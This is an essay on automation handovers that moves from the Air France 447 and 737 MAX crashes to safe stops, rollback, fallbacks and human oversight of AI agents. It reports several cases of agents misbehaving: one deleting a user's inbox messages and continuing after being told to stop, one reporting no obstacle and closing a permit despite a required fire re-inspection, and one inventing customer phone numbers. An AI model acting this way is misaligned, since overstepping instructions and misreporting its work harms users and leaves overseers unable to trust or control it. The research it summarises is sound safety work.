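The BEA also studied 13 earlier flights in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed while cruising. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and the stall warning sounded in nine. No crew appears to have carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four misidentified the problem. But the crews all kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents, and all later got the autopilot back.

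Confusion was therefore normal, and most crews got through it because they stayed at roughly the same altitude. In 2003, after ice blocked at least two probes, a TAM crew pulled up hard, much as the Air France pilot did. But they pushed the nose down firmly when the stall warning sounded, and stayed within 600 feet of their original altitude. The Air France crew climbed much farther and didn't lower the nose enough when the warning came.

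The manufacturer, the airline and the regulators knew that ice could block the probes. They considered the risk under control because a written procedure existed and no earlier event had ended badly, but they hadn't noticed that crews weren't using the procedure.

### The pilot Boeing assumed

Nine years later, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a safety assessment that relied on a similar mistaken assumption about pilots. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board used preliminary accident reports to compare the crews' responses with Boeing's assumptions.

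The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to bring the nose down. MCAS ran only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If the sensor's reading stayed high after the pilots had corrected the stabiliser, the software moved it again five seconds later.

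Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the control column and, if the movement continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting off its electric motor. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions.

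On that basis Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The FAA's ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic outcomes, so the assumed pilot response helped to justify a design in which one bad sensor could trigger the software.

Boeing had tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but the test moved the stabiliser without simulating a failed sensor, so the pilots didn't get the warnings that a failed sensor would also cause.

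On the accident flights, the left control column shook from take-off to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the crews saw warnings that their airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. After the flaps came up, the nose started to drop. The crews had to work out that the stabiliser was the urgent problem while several other alerts drew their attention to other problems.

On the Lion Air flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully the last few times. They never cut off the motor.

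The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, but only after the second movement of the stabiliser. They hadn't fully corrected its position, so they had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level. The flight data suggest that they later switched the motor back on. The software moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft dived. The crew had remembered part of the procedure, but Boeing's assessment depended on pilots acting before the forces built up.

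A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. They noticed what the stabiliser was doing after several movements, and the captain cut off the motor. He turned it back on, saw the problem return, and cut it off for good. This is evidence that a crew could save the aircraft, but this crew too took longer to recognise the problem than Boeing had assumed.

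The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. According to Aerospace America, one was to test, before the MAX returned to service, how "all possible flight deck alerts and indications" affect pilots' recognition and response. The NTSB also called for better ways to check assumptions about pilots across the certification process. Those assumptions matter beyond MCAS because Boeing also used them to assess flight controls on all its models.

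The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle of attack became too high. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. The new design relies less on the pilot as a fallback, which is a better remedy than merely assuming that pilots react more slowly.

The BEA had found the same weakness in the A330. The aircraft's assessors had also classified the loss of airspeed as "major", because they expected crews to keep control of the flight path, diagnose the problem quickly and apply the procedure. Crews must control the aircraft before they can diagnose the problem, so a crew that loses control cannot apply the procedure as planned.

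### Which skills survive

We can't tell from these accidents whether automation had weakened the pilots' skills, because we don't know how the same pilots would have flown without it. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this more directly in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They asked 16 active airline pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about five hours in two sessions, using different levels of automation.

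In the survey, 11 of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to maintain their skills. Only two sometimes switched off the flight director as well. None practised navigating by the older radio beacons without the flight management computer, which plans and follows the route.

The table shows how the pilots did while descending towards the airport. A pilot missed an assignment if they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

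| | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed speed assignments | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Missed altitude assignments | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Share of time thinking about something other than the flight | 20% | 12% | 7% |

The differences in speed and altitude weren't statistically significant. The pilots made more speed errors when they had to break off a landing and climb away, which is a busier part of the flight. They missed 14 of 64 speed assignments when they flew it by hand. But Casner and colleagues judged that the pilots' manual skills were mostly intact.

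The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires than with handling the aircraft. Without the flight management computer, they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments by an average of 4,686 feet. Errors that large are more likely to come from losing track of the next step than from imprecise handling.

The pilots also faced three instrument failures with the automatic warnings disabled. In one, a blockage made every airspeed display wrong in the same way, so comparing the displays wouldn't reveal the fault. Casner and colleagues found that pilots had more frequent and serious problems with cognitive tasks, including recognising failures, than with handling the aircraft. Their performance on the cognitive tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

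This fits an older result they cite. In 1971, researchers retested pilots after four months without flying and found that well-learned hand-eye skills had survived much better than the ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight.

Bainbridge's claim about manual skill therefore looks too strong for experienced pilots, but her claim about knowledge looks right. The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, though, so it can't show how much skill these pilots had lost. They had also had long careers in which to learn the basics well. Bainbridge worried that automated systems might be relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have.

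The experiment also can't show how the pilots would have coped with a real emergency, because they knew they were being tested and nobody's life was at risk.

### Training for something unexpected

The BEA considered surprise a major reason for the Air France pilot's first reaction. The sudden loss of the autopilot, after minutes of worrying about turbulence, may explain why he pulled so hard on the stick, but it less easily explains why he kept pulling.

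Airline training did little to prepare pilots for this. The co-pilots had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew a stall was coming and had prepared the response. At cruising altitude the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller, so a little turbulence can set off the stall warning in alternate law. Crews on other flights often thought such warnings were false.

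A pilot who trains for a known failure learns the recovery but gets little practice in recognising when to use it. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that instructors can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so they should teach general strategies and use rare events that the instructor knows about but the trainee doesn't.

A manual wasn't enough either. Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of flying at high altitude, but the co-pilots' actions suggest they hadn't absorbed this material. Bainbridge had warned that people understand and remember little of what they are taught in a classroom unless they also do practical exercises.

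In 2011 the BEA recommended that European regulators require pilots to regularly practise flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. Since 2019 the FAA has required US airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls and flying by hand without reliable airspeed. These exercises address the skills that failed on Air France 447. They will help less with a new combination of alerts like the one on the MAX, unless instructors also vary the scenarios and stop announcing them in advance.

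Flying by hand more often on ordinary flights may also help, partly because it keeps pilots' minds on the flight. The pilots in the 747 simulator spent about a third as much time on unrelated thoughts when they flew without the autopilot or flight director as when the autopilot was on. But holding a heading by hand gives little practice in diagnosing a failed instrument, so airlines have to teach that separately.

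### What the safety record can show

The obvious reply to Bainbridge is that automated airliners are very safe. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to remove the automation, but it tells us little about how well handovers work. An accident of this kind requires a handover and then a failure by the crew, so its rate is the product of the two:

> accidents per flight = handovers per flight × share of handovers that fail

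Suppose, with invented numbers, that the automation hands over an emergency once in 10,000 flights and crews fail in 1 of every 100 handovers, which makes one accident per million flights. Engineers then improve the automation so that it hands over only once in 100,000 flights, but crews get less practice and now fail in 1 of every 20 handovers. The accident rate halves to one in two million flights, although each handover is five times as likely to end in an accident.

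A pilot who flies 500 times a year would have had such a handover about once every 20 years with the old automation, and would have one about once every 200 years with the new. Most pilots would therefore experience one only in a simulator, so training would be nearly all the preparation they get, as Bainbridge argued about successful systems.

We'd need records of successful handovers to measure how often handovers fail. Investigators examine fatal accidents in detail, but the BEA found that crews often described lesser incidents too imprecisely for proper analysis. It knew of other airspeed failures that it couldn't study for lack of data.

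The 13 flights it studied are a small sample, like Autoland's single emergency landing. If one crew in five lost control, there would be about a 5% chance of all 13 crews keeping it. The sample also wasn't random, since these were the flights for which airlines could supply crew reports and flight data.

### One pilot in the cruise

Some manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests. This would leave one fewer person on the flight deck in the phase of flight when Air France 447 got into trouble. In 2025, EASA concluded from its research that, with current cockpits, nobody could yet adequately show that this is as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

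Air France 447 had three pilots, and the captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected. He reached the cockpit 52 seconds after his colleagues first called him, when the aircraft had already stalled. He had to work out what was happening without having seen how it began, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. A pilot woken from deep sleep might well take longer.

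The second co-pilot made a difference at first. He noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend, and the nose came down from about 11 degrees to 6. Then he went back to looking for the fault, and the climb continued. A lone pilot would have had nobody to point out the climb, but having a second pilot wasn't enough to save the aircraft. A second pilot is a safeguard only if someone keeps watching the flight path.

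Supporters of flying with fewer pilots can argue that better automation should handle the first minute. On Air France 447, a system that held the wings level and the nose and thrust steady would have given the crew time to find out what was wrong. Such a system could keep working when the Pitot probes failed, because it doesn't need them to measure the aircraft's attitude. But it would also have to make the failure obvious. Bainbridge warned that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, and a pilot flying alone would have nobody to help spot it.

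## What a safe stop and a degraded mode mean for an AI agent

Unlike an airliner in flight, an AI agent can stop at any moment, because a developer can end its program. But the agent may have changed other systems before it stops, and those changes remain afterward.

### Five ways to interrupt a database move

Suppose a company uses an agent to move 10,000 customer accounts from an old database to a new one. The agent first opens the old database to outside connections so that the new system can reach it. It then moves the accounts in batches of 100, taking about a minute per batch. For each batch, it locks the accounts so that nobody can change them, copies them, collects any payments due, and unlocks them. At the end, it closes the old database and emails every customer a new login link. Halfway through batch 41, its language model starts to respond late or not at all.

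The table lists five ways the software around the model could respond to a fault, using Stolte and colleagues' terms.

| Response | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | Nothing | Fail-unsafe, because 100 accounts stay locked and the old database stays open |
| Undo the work | A tested way to reverse every step | Fail-safe |
| Finish the batch, close the old database, then halt | A way to do both without the model | Fail-safe |
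| Drop to read-only access | Permissions that the model can't change | Fail-unsafe in the middle of a batch, because the agent can't unlock anything |
| Hand the task to a fixed script | A script that can handle the remaining accounts | Fail-operational if it works as well as the agent, fail-degraded if it is slower or skips difficult accounts |

Switching an agent to read-only access prevents it from doing new damage. But if the switch comes in the middle of a batch, the agent can't clean up, because unlocking accounts and closing a database are changes too. It can at least tell staff which accounts are stuck.

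An agent that halts at once reaches the equivalent of a minimal risk condition, but not a safe state, because the 100 customers with locked accounts can't use them until someone releases the lock.

The payments cause a less visible problem. The agent may have sent a charge to the payment provider and halted before the reply came back, so its records don't show whether the customer has paid. Suppose it attempts 10,000 charges, the reply to 1 in 1,000 gets lost, and half of those charges went through. Retrying all ten would charge five customers twice, while retrying none would leave the other five uncharged.

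The open database is like a car stopped in a traffic lane, because the danger grows the longer it stays that way. If the agent halts at 2 am on a Saturday and staff return at 9 am on Monday, the database is exposed for 55 hours. Finishing the move would have taken about one hour.

The best response also depends on why the agent has to stop. Suppose a monitor interrupts it because it has been inventing phone numbers for customers who have none on file. Finishing batch 41 would add more false numbers, and undoing only that batch would leave the false numbers in the first 40.

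### Creating a safe state where none exists

The simplest remedy is a time limit. If each lock expires after five minutes, a halted agent blocks its customers for five minutes at most. If the old database closes by itself after two hours, nobody has to remember to close it. But a slow agent looks the same as a halted one. If 1 batch in 1,000 takes longer than five minutes, there is almost a 10% chance over 100 batches that a lock expires while the agent is still working. A customer could then change an account that the agent has already copied, and the new database would keep the outdated version. To prevent this, the software has to reject any batch whose lock has expired.

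A transaction is a group of database changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent halts halfway through copying a batch, the database discards the incomplete copy. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole run, which counts as complete only if it meets the task's conditions and breaks none of the rules that must always hold. In the database move, one such rule might be that every customer has exactly one active account.

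Transactions cause problems when they last long. Moving all 10,000 accounts in one transaction could keep them all locked for 100 minutes, whereas moving them in batches of 100 locks each batch for only a minute. Transactions also don't protect systems that take no part in them, such as the payment provider and the customers' inboxes.

Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a system's state, have a similar limit. If the company restores the agent to a checkpoint from before a payment, the agent has no record of the payment and may make it again. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer beneath agents, a local transaction or a log of past steps is not enough when an action has effects outside the system. If an action's outcome is unknown, the design blocks automatic retries until there is enough evidence of what happened. The company could also give each request a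 permanent identifier, so that the provider can recognise and ignore a repeated charge. The agent could then safely retry all ten uncertain payments.

In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas, which split a long database transaction into short ones and pair each with a compensating action that reverses its effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. The customer has paid for a trip that can't go ahead, so the agent has to cancel both bookings.

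The order of the compensating actions matters. In the database move, the agent may need a payment reference from the new account to make a refund, so it must refund the payment before deleting the account. The saga software in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) therefore makes outside calls one at a time, which is slower than running several at once, and undoes them in reverse order.

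Designers disagree about whether a language model should work out the compensating actions. In SagaLLM, which *POLAR* (2026) describes, a language model writes them while it plans the task. Perera and colleagues object that the model may choose the wrong action or give it the wrong inputs. Their software logs every tool call. After a failure it retries, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally reverses the logged actions. It gets the action that reverses each call, such as cancelling a flight that was booked, from the tools' descriptions or from the developer, and asks a model only if neither supplies it. In their tests on complex problems, the software was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery planned by a language model, in both running time and the amount of text the models had to process.

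### Steps that nobody can undo

A compensating action rarely restores exactly what was there before.

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy an account | Delete the copy | Nothing, if nobody has used it |
| Collect a payment | Refund it | Bank fees, or an overdraft that the payment caused |
| Open the old database | Close it | Copies that an intruder made while it was open |
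| Email a login link | Send a correction | The first email, which the customer may already have acted on |

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, notes that such outside effects often can't be undone because the agent doesn't own the systems where they happen. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined included any way to roll back. These are research works, so the share is weak evidence about commercial products.

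If Perera and colleagues' software can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, a simplification they acknowledge. An email tool usually has no "unsend" counterpart, so the software could treat sending 10,000 emails as having no side effects.

The opposite assumption is safer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and requiring explicit authorisation for irreversible ones. It acknowledges that rollback is the part of its design furthest ahead of the software companies use today. Rollback is harder when several agents work on the same data. If a second agent has already sent invoices based on the new accounts, reversing the first agent's work makes those invoices wrong.

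Designers can also put the irreversible steps last. The agent can reverse most of the move until the first email goes out. Once 3,000 customers have their links, undoing the move would break those links, so it is usually better to finish. The first email works like the alert height in an automatic landing, below which the crew can continue despite a fault. Staff should therefore check the copies before the first email goes out.

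An undo also needs time and permission. Suppose the agent moves one batch a minute, reversing a batch takes half a minute, and the agent's access expires after two hours, which is long enough to finish the move. Under the switching rule for aircraft backups, the agent has to start any undo within the first 80 minutes, because reversing 80 minutes of work takes another 40. If it started after batch 81 or later, its access would expire before the undo was finished. *Always-On Agents* found no work that tested whether an agent's actions can be rolled back after its authority has lapsed.

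### A telescope with four levels of fallback

Some published agents have a defined fallback. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes an agent system that Tong, Lin and colleagues deployed on a solar telescope in Ganyu, on the Chinese coast, in April 2026. It chooses what to observe based on clouds, wind and solar activity. The system has four levels because the connection at such stations can be unstable.

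| Level | When it applies | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation | A remote language model |
| 1 | The network is down | A smaller model on site, working from plain data summaries |
| 2 | The local model also fails | The older rule-based scheduler |
| 3 | Last resort | People |

A monitor tests the connection to the language model, and after three failures in a row, each with a five-second time limit, the system drops to level 1 in less than a minute. The rule-based scheduler at level 2 resembles the Boeing 777's secondary controller in that it is simpler than what it replaces and had already run the telescope for two and a half years. Level 1 is less proven, since Tong and colleagues haven't yet measured how well the local model performs.

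A single successful call returns the system to level 0, which may be too soon if the connection is unstable. If half of the attempts failed at random, the system would on average drop a level after 14 attempts and return after two. Drone designers avoid this switching back and forth by requiring a larger margin before the main controller resumes.

The monitor detects only lost connections. To guard against bad decisions, the system relies on six layers of checks, from instructions in the model's prompt to limits in the electronics and mechanical stops on the telescope. These checks reject commands that are malformed or out of range, but a permitted command can still set the instrument to the wrong task during a flare, when the old rules might have recorded something useful. That mistake would waste observing time without damaging the telescope. Tong and colleagues' conclusion that the system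 can never be less capable than the automation it replaced is therefore too strong.

### What a traffic controller loses without its language model

Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, measured in simulation how much a fallback reduces performance. SIGMA controls the traffic lights at a junction. A language model reads messages about emergency vehicles, such as an ambulance heading from north to south, and lists the movements that need priority. A separate controller, trained by trial and error, chooses the lights. If the model doesn't respond, the list is blank and the controller uses only queue lengths and waiting times.

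| Chance that the model fails | Average wait, emergency vehicles | Average wait, all vehicles | Vehicles let through per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 s | 77.5 s | 9.26 |
| 10% | 28.4 s | 76.8 s | 9.98 |
| 50% | 47.9 s | 76.2 s | 10.15 |
| 100% | 72.4 s | 74.9 s | 10.31 |

Without the model, the lights no longer give way to ambulances, so emergency vehicles wait three times as long and the junction as a whole runs slightly better. A degraded mode has to be judged by the function it has lost, because the average for all vehicles would make this failure look like an improvement. Whether SIGMA is fail-degraded or fail-unsafe without its model depends on whether 72 seconds is an acceptable wait for an ambulance. The wait is 91 seconds under lights that follow a fixed timetable.

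These results need some caution. Payra and colleagues also report that 84.7% of emergency vehicles still got through within 60 seconds without the model. They give the sample as 50 vehicles, but 84.7% of 50 is not a whole number.

The experiment also covers only failures the system notices. If the model misread the message and gave priority to the wrong road, the list wouldn't be blank, so the fallback wouldn't start. The ambulance could then wait longer than it would without a model.

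### How well agents follow emergency procedures

A company could also ask an agent to carry out the fallback procedure itself. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this in a simulated cockpit. It includes 73 emergencies for two types of light aircraft, such as engine failures, electrical fires and landing gear that won't extend. The model played the pilot who monitors the instruments and operates the systems, while an imagined colleague flew. A run succeeded only if the model reached every goal in the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule. Each of the 12 models attempted every task three times. The table shows the three best and the weakest.

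| Model | Successful runs | Runs without a safety violation | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model completed only part of the procedure. It achieved the critical outcome, such as restarting the engine, but left other required settings wrong. In nearly all the rest, it missed a critical outcome. Only 20 runs reached every goal but broke a safety rule.

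Yuan and colleagues read 557 failed runs by four of the models to find out why they failed. The most common problem, in 54.4% of the runs, was inconsistency, mainly skipping a step that the same model had carried out in another run. In another 39.1%, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook. For example, deepseek-v4-pro left a standby battery off while restoring power after an electrical fire, because switching it off had been part of the fire procedure. In a rarer type of failure, qwen3.7-max saw an active fire warning and decided it was left over from a fire that had gone out.

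The models had no handbook or checklist, so they had to rely on what they already knew. Pilots would have both, and the study did not test any for comparison. The scores are therefore poor evidence of how an agent would do with the right checklist, but better evidence against letting an agent improvise its fallback. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 80% of its runs on one set of ordinary tasks, but in only 40% on tasks where general knowledge conflicted with the aircraft's handbook. A company's database is likely to have its own peculiarities, so the company's staff should write down the steps for safely stopping a move.

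A fixed script would also remove the inconsistency, because it runs the same steps every time. But someone or something still has to choose the right script, and a script for a dropped connection won't help if the problem is invented phone numbers.

### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

The FAA's one-in-a-billion limit relies on known failure rates for an aircraft's parts. Nobody has certified such a rate for a language-model agent, and tests of the current size couldn't establish one. Even if a model had passed all 219 of its runs in the cockpit, we could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about 1.4%. That estimate is generous because the runs repeat the same 73 tasks. A new version of the model would also need a new test.

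Some aviation rules, such as the FAA's ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe, can be applied without knowing a failure rate. Designers of an agent can likewise assume that the model will be wrong at any given step and work out what would happen next. In the database move, a wrong decision to send 10,000 emails is a single failure with nothing to stop it, so a separate check has to happen before the emails are sent.

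The FAA's requirement to prove that failures are independent is also useful for companies that want a second model to check or replace the first. Yuan and colleagues found that at least three of the four models they examined, though built by different companies, sometimes gave the same type of mistaken reason for departing from the handbook. A second model may therefore make the same mistake as the first.

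The rule about hidden failures also applies to undo scripts. A script that worked in January may fail in June because someone has changed the database, and nobody will notice until they need it. If such a script breaks once in 1,000 days on average, the FAA's guideline for hidden failures would call for a test every day. Daily testing takes little effort for software because the test can run automatically on a copy.

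An agreed operating domain is harder to transfer to AI agents, though agents with narrow jobs can have one. SIGMA assumes a junction with four similar approaches, and Tong and colleagues say they haven't tested their telescope system in heavy snow or dust storms. A general-purpose agent has no comparable list of conditions. Its owner can limit its tools, its spending and the records it may open, but can't list in advance every document it will read.

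The most serious difference arises when an agent misunderstands its situation. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) describes an agent that handles building permits. A summary lists a building as having passed every inspection, and a simulated user presses the agent to hurry. The agent checks the original records, which show that the fire-safety inspection has to be repeated. It then writes that it found no obstacle and moves the permit to final closeout.

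A rule to stop when records conflict would not have helped if the agent itself had to apply it, because it had just reported that there was no conflict. Across the 12 models tested, the agents behaved unsafely in more than 60% of the runs with this kind of misleading information. The tests were built to provoke mistakes, used simulated tools, and relied on language models both to apply the pressure and to judge the results, so the figure doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

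Cars have this problem too, as the Cruise crash showed. But car designers can give the fallback its own sensors and software, as in Safe Halt. In SagaLLM, language models plan the task, check the results and work out how to reverse them, so one misunderstanding can affect all three steps. The remedy is to put the trigger outside the model. A few lines of ordinary code could read the inspection record and keep the permit open until the status is "passed". STRATUS, another system that *POLAR* describes, uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse a group of actions.

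Agents are in some respects easier to make safe than vehicles. An agent can first move all 10,000 accounts into a test database, and staff can compare the results before any customer depends on them. A car can't test a turn on a copy of the surrounding traffic before making it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act uses some of the same vocabulary for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interrupt such a system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and "backup or fail-safe plans" are one way it gives to do this.

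The Act doesn't define a safe state. On a natural reading, a button that only ends the program isn't enough if it leaves accounts locked or a database open. Article 14 requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, and Article 15 presents fail-safe plans as an option, so providers have some room to argue about how much they must build. An agent that turns down loan applications is probably high-risk under the Act, but the agent that moves the database probably isn't.

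These duties don't apply yet because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Providers could use the time to press the stop button at every step of a task in a test system and record what each stop leaves behind.

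## Handing an AI agent's task to a person

A stop button helps only if somebody presses it at the right moment. Many agents also rely on people to approve risky steps and to finish tasks that the agent can't. Stopping to ask a human works as a fallback only if that person knows enough to decide and can do something the software couldn't.

People can step in at different moments, and they need to know different things at each.

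| What the person does | What they must know | Counterpart in vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Approves an action before it happens | What it will change, whether the task calls for it, and whether anyone can undo it | Remote staff confirming that a robotaxi may cross a dark junction |
| Interrupts a run | What the agent is doing, what it should be doing, and what a sudden stop would leave behind | A level 2 driver, or the pilot who monitors |
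| Takes over a half-finished task | What is done, what isn't, why the agent did it that way, and what can't wait | A level 3 driver after a takeover request |

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that the person needs an independent basis for judging the agent, and that their decision must stop it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop.

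### Approving one action at a time

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this rate proves little by itself. Anthropic then hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study, but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command.

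Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the decline, but five out of six testers missed the danger even at the start.

Anthropic's automated check, in which software reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. In August 2026 Anthropic made the check the default for most subscribers. Simon Willison, who blogs about AI software, agrees that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but notes that the check misses 11%.

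A person would have added little to the software check. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the software let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89%. The testers would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the software's. The commands that got past the software were probably harder for people to catch too.

Anthropic sells the product, and its testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code falls back to asking the user, who may not have followed the work for the past hour.

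Non-programmers did better in Yan's experiment, though not well. Each of 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. They took about 8 seconds per request. A level 3 driver gets 10 seconds because the car is moving, but these people had no time limit.

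For a second group, a model sent only ten actions for approval, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 54% of those that went too far, so fewer requests didn't make them more careful. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Nothing real was at stake for any of the groups, which may have made people more willing to approve.

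### Watching and interrupting

Users rely less on approvals as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

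Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but the data don't show how often users should have stepped in and didn't. Some interruptions had nothing to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about a third supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

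Most turns are short enough to watch easily, and half last less than about 45 seconds. But the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Bainbridge thought no one could watch a quiet display for more than half an hour.

People who do look often miss the error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to write six small programs with a coding agent. In two of the six, the researchers planted a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch, and the instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed one. Most of them didn't know that anything was wrong, whereas a driver who has lost track of the traffic usually knows it.

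Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits the worry about pilots losing practice, because people seem to learn to catch errors by doing the work rather than supervising it. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote all their code.

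A visible failure made people more alert, but not for long. Straight after a task in which the tests had failed, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one faultless task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the 11 cases came from only six people. The effect of feedback may last longer. Participants caught 10 of 36 defects in the first half and, after seeing the results of their first three programs, 18 of 35 in the second half, though by then they had also had more practice.

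Supervision can help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent that operates websites were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page, much as the Air France co-pilot went back to looking for the fault and stopped paying attention to the climb.

### When requests pile up

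During the San Francisco blackout, the cars stood still while requests for help queued up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where the work instead kept moving and people checked less of it.

In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI. They measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

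| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so roughly nine times as many went through without one. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

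Developers didn't reverse changes any more often than before, and AI-written changes didn't lead to noticeably more bug fixes. He et al. consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. Much of the old reviewing may also have been unnecessary.

The problem is worst for people who run many agents at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of the changes that people had written, and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those written with AI. For people running fleets of agents, the share of changes reviewed fell below 30%. But humans had reviewed only about half of these people's changes in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents don't explain the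 whole gap.

Developers have responded by using AI to review code too. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand changes or guide their review, but the results don't suggest that this solves the volume problem.

### Picking up a half-finished task

Many of an agent's tasks can wait, which makes a takeover easier than in a car or an aircraft. A pull request can be left overnight, and the person can then spend an hour on it. But the person often sees only the agent's log, whereas a driver taking over can look at the road.

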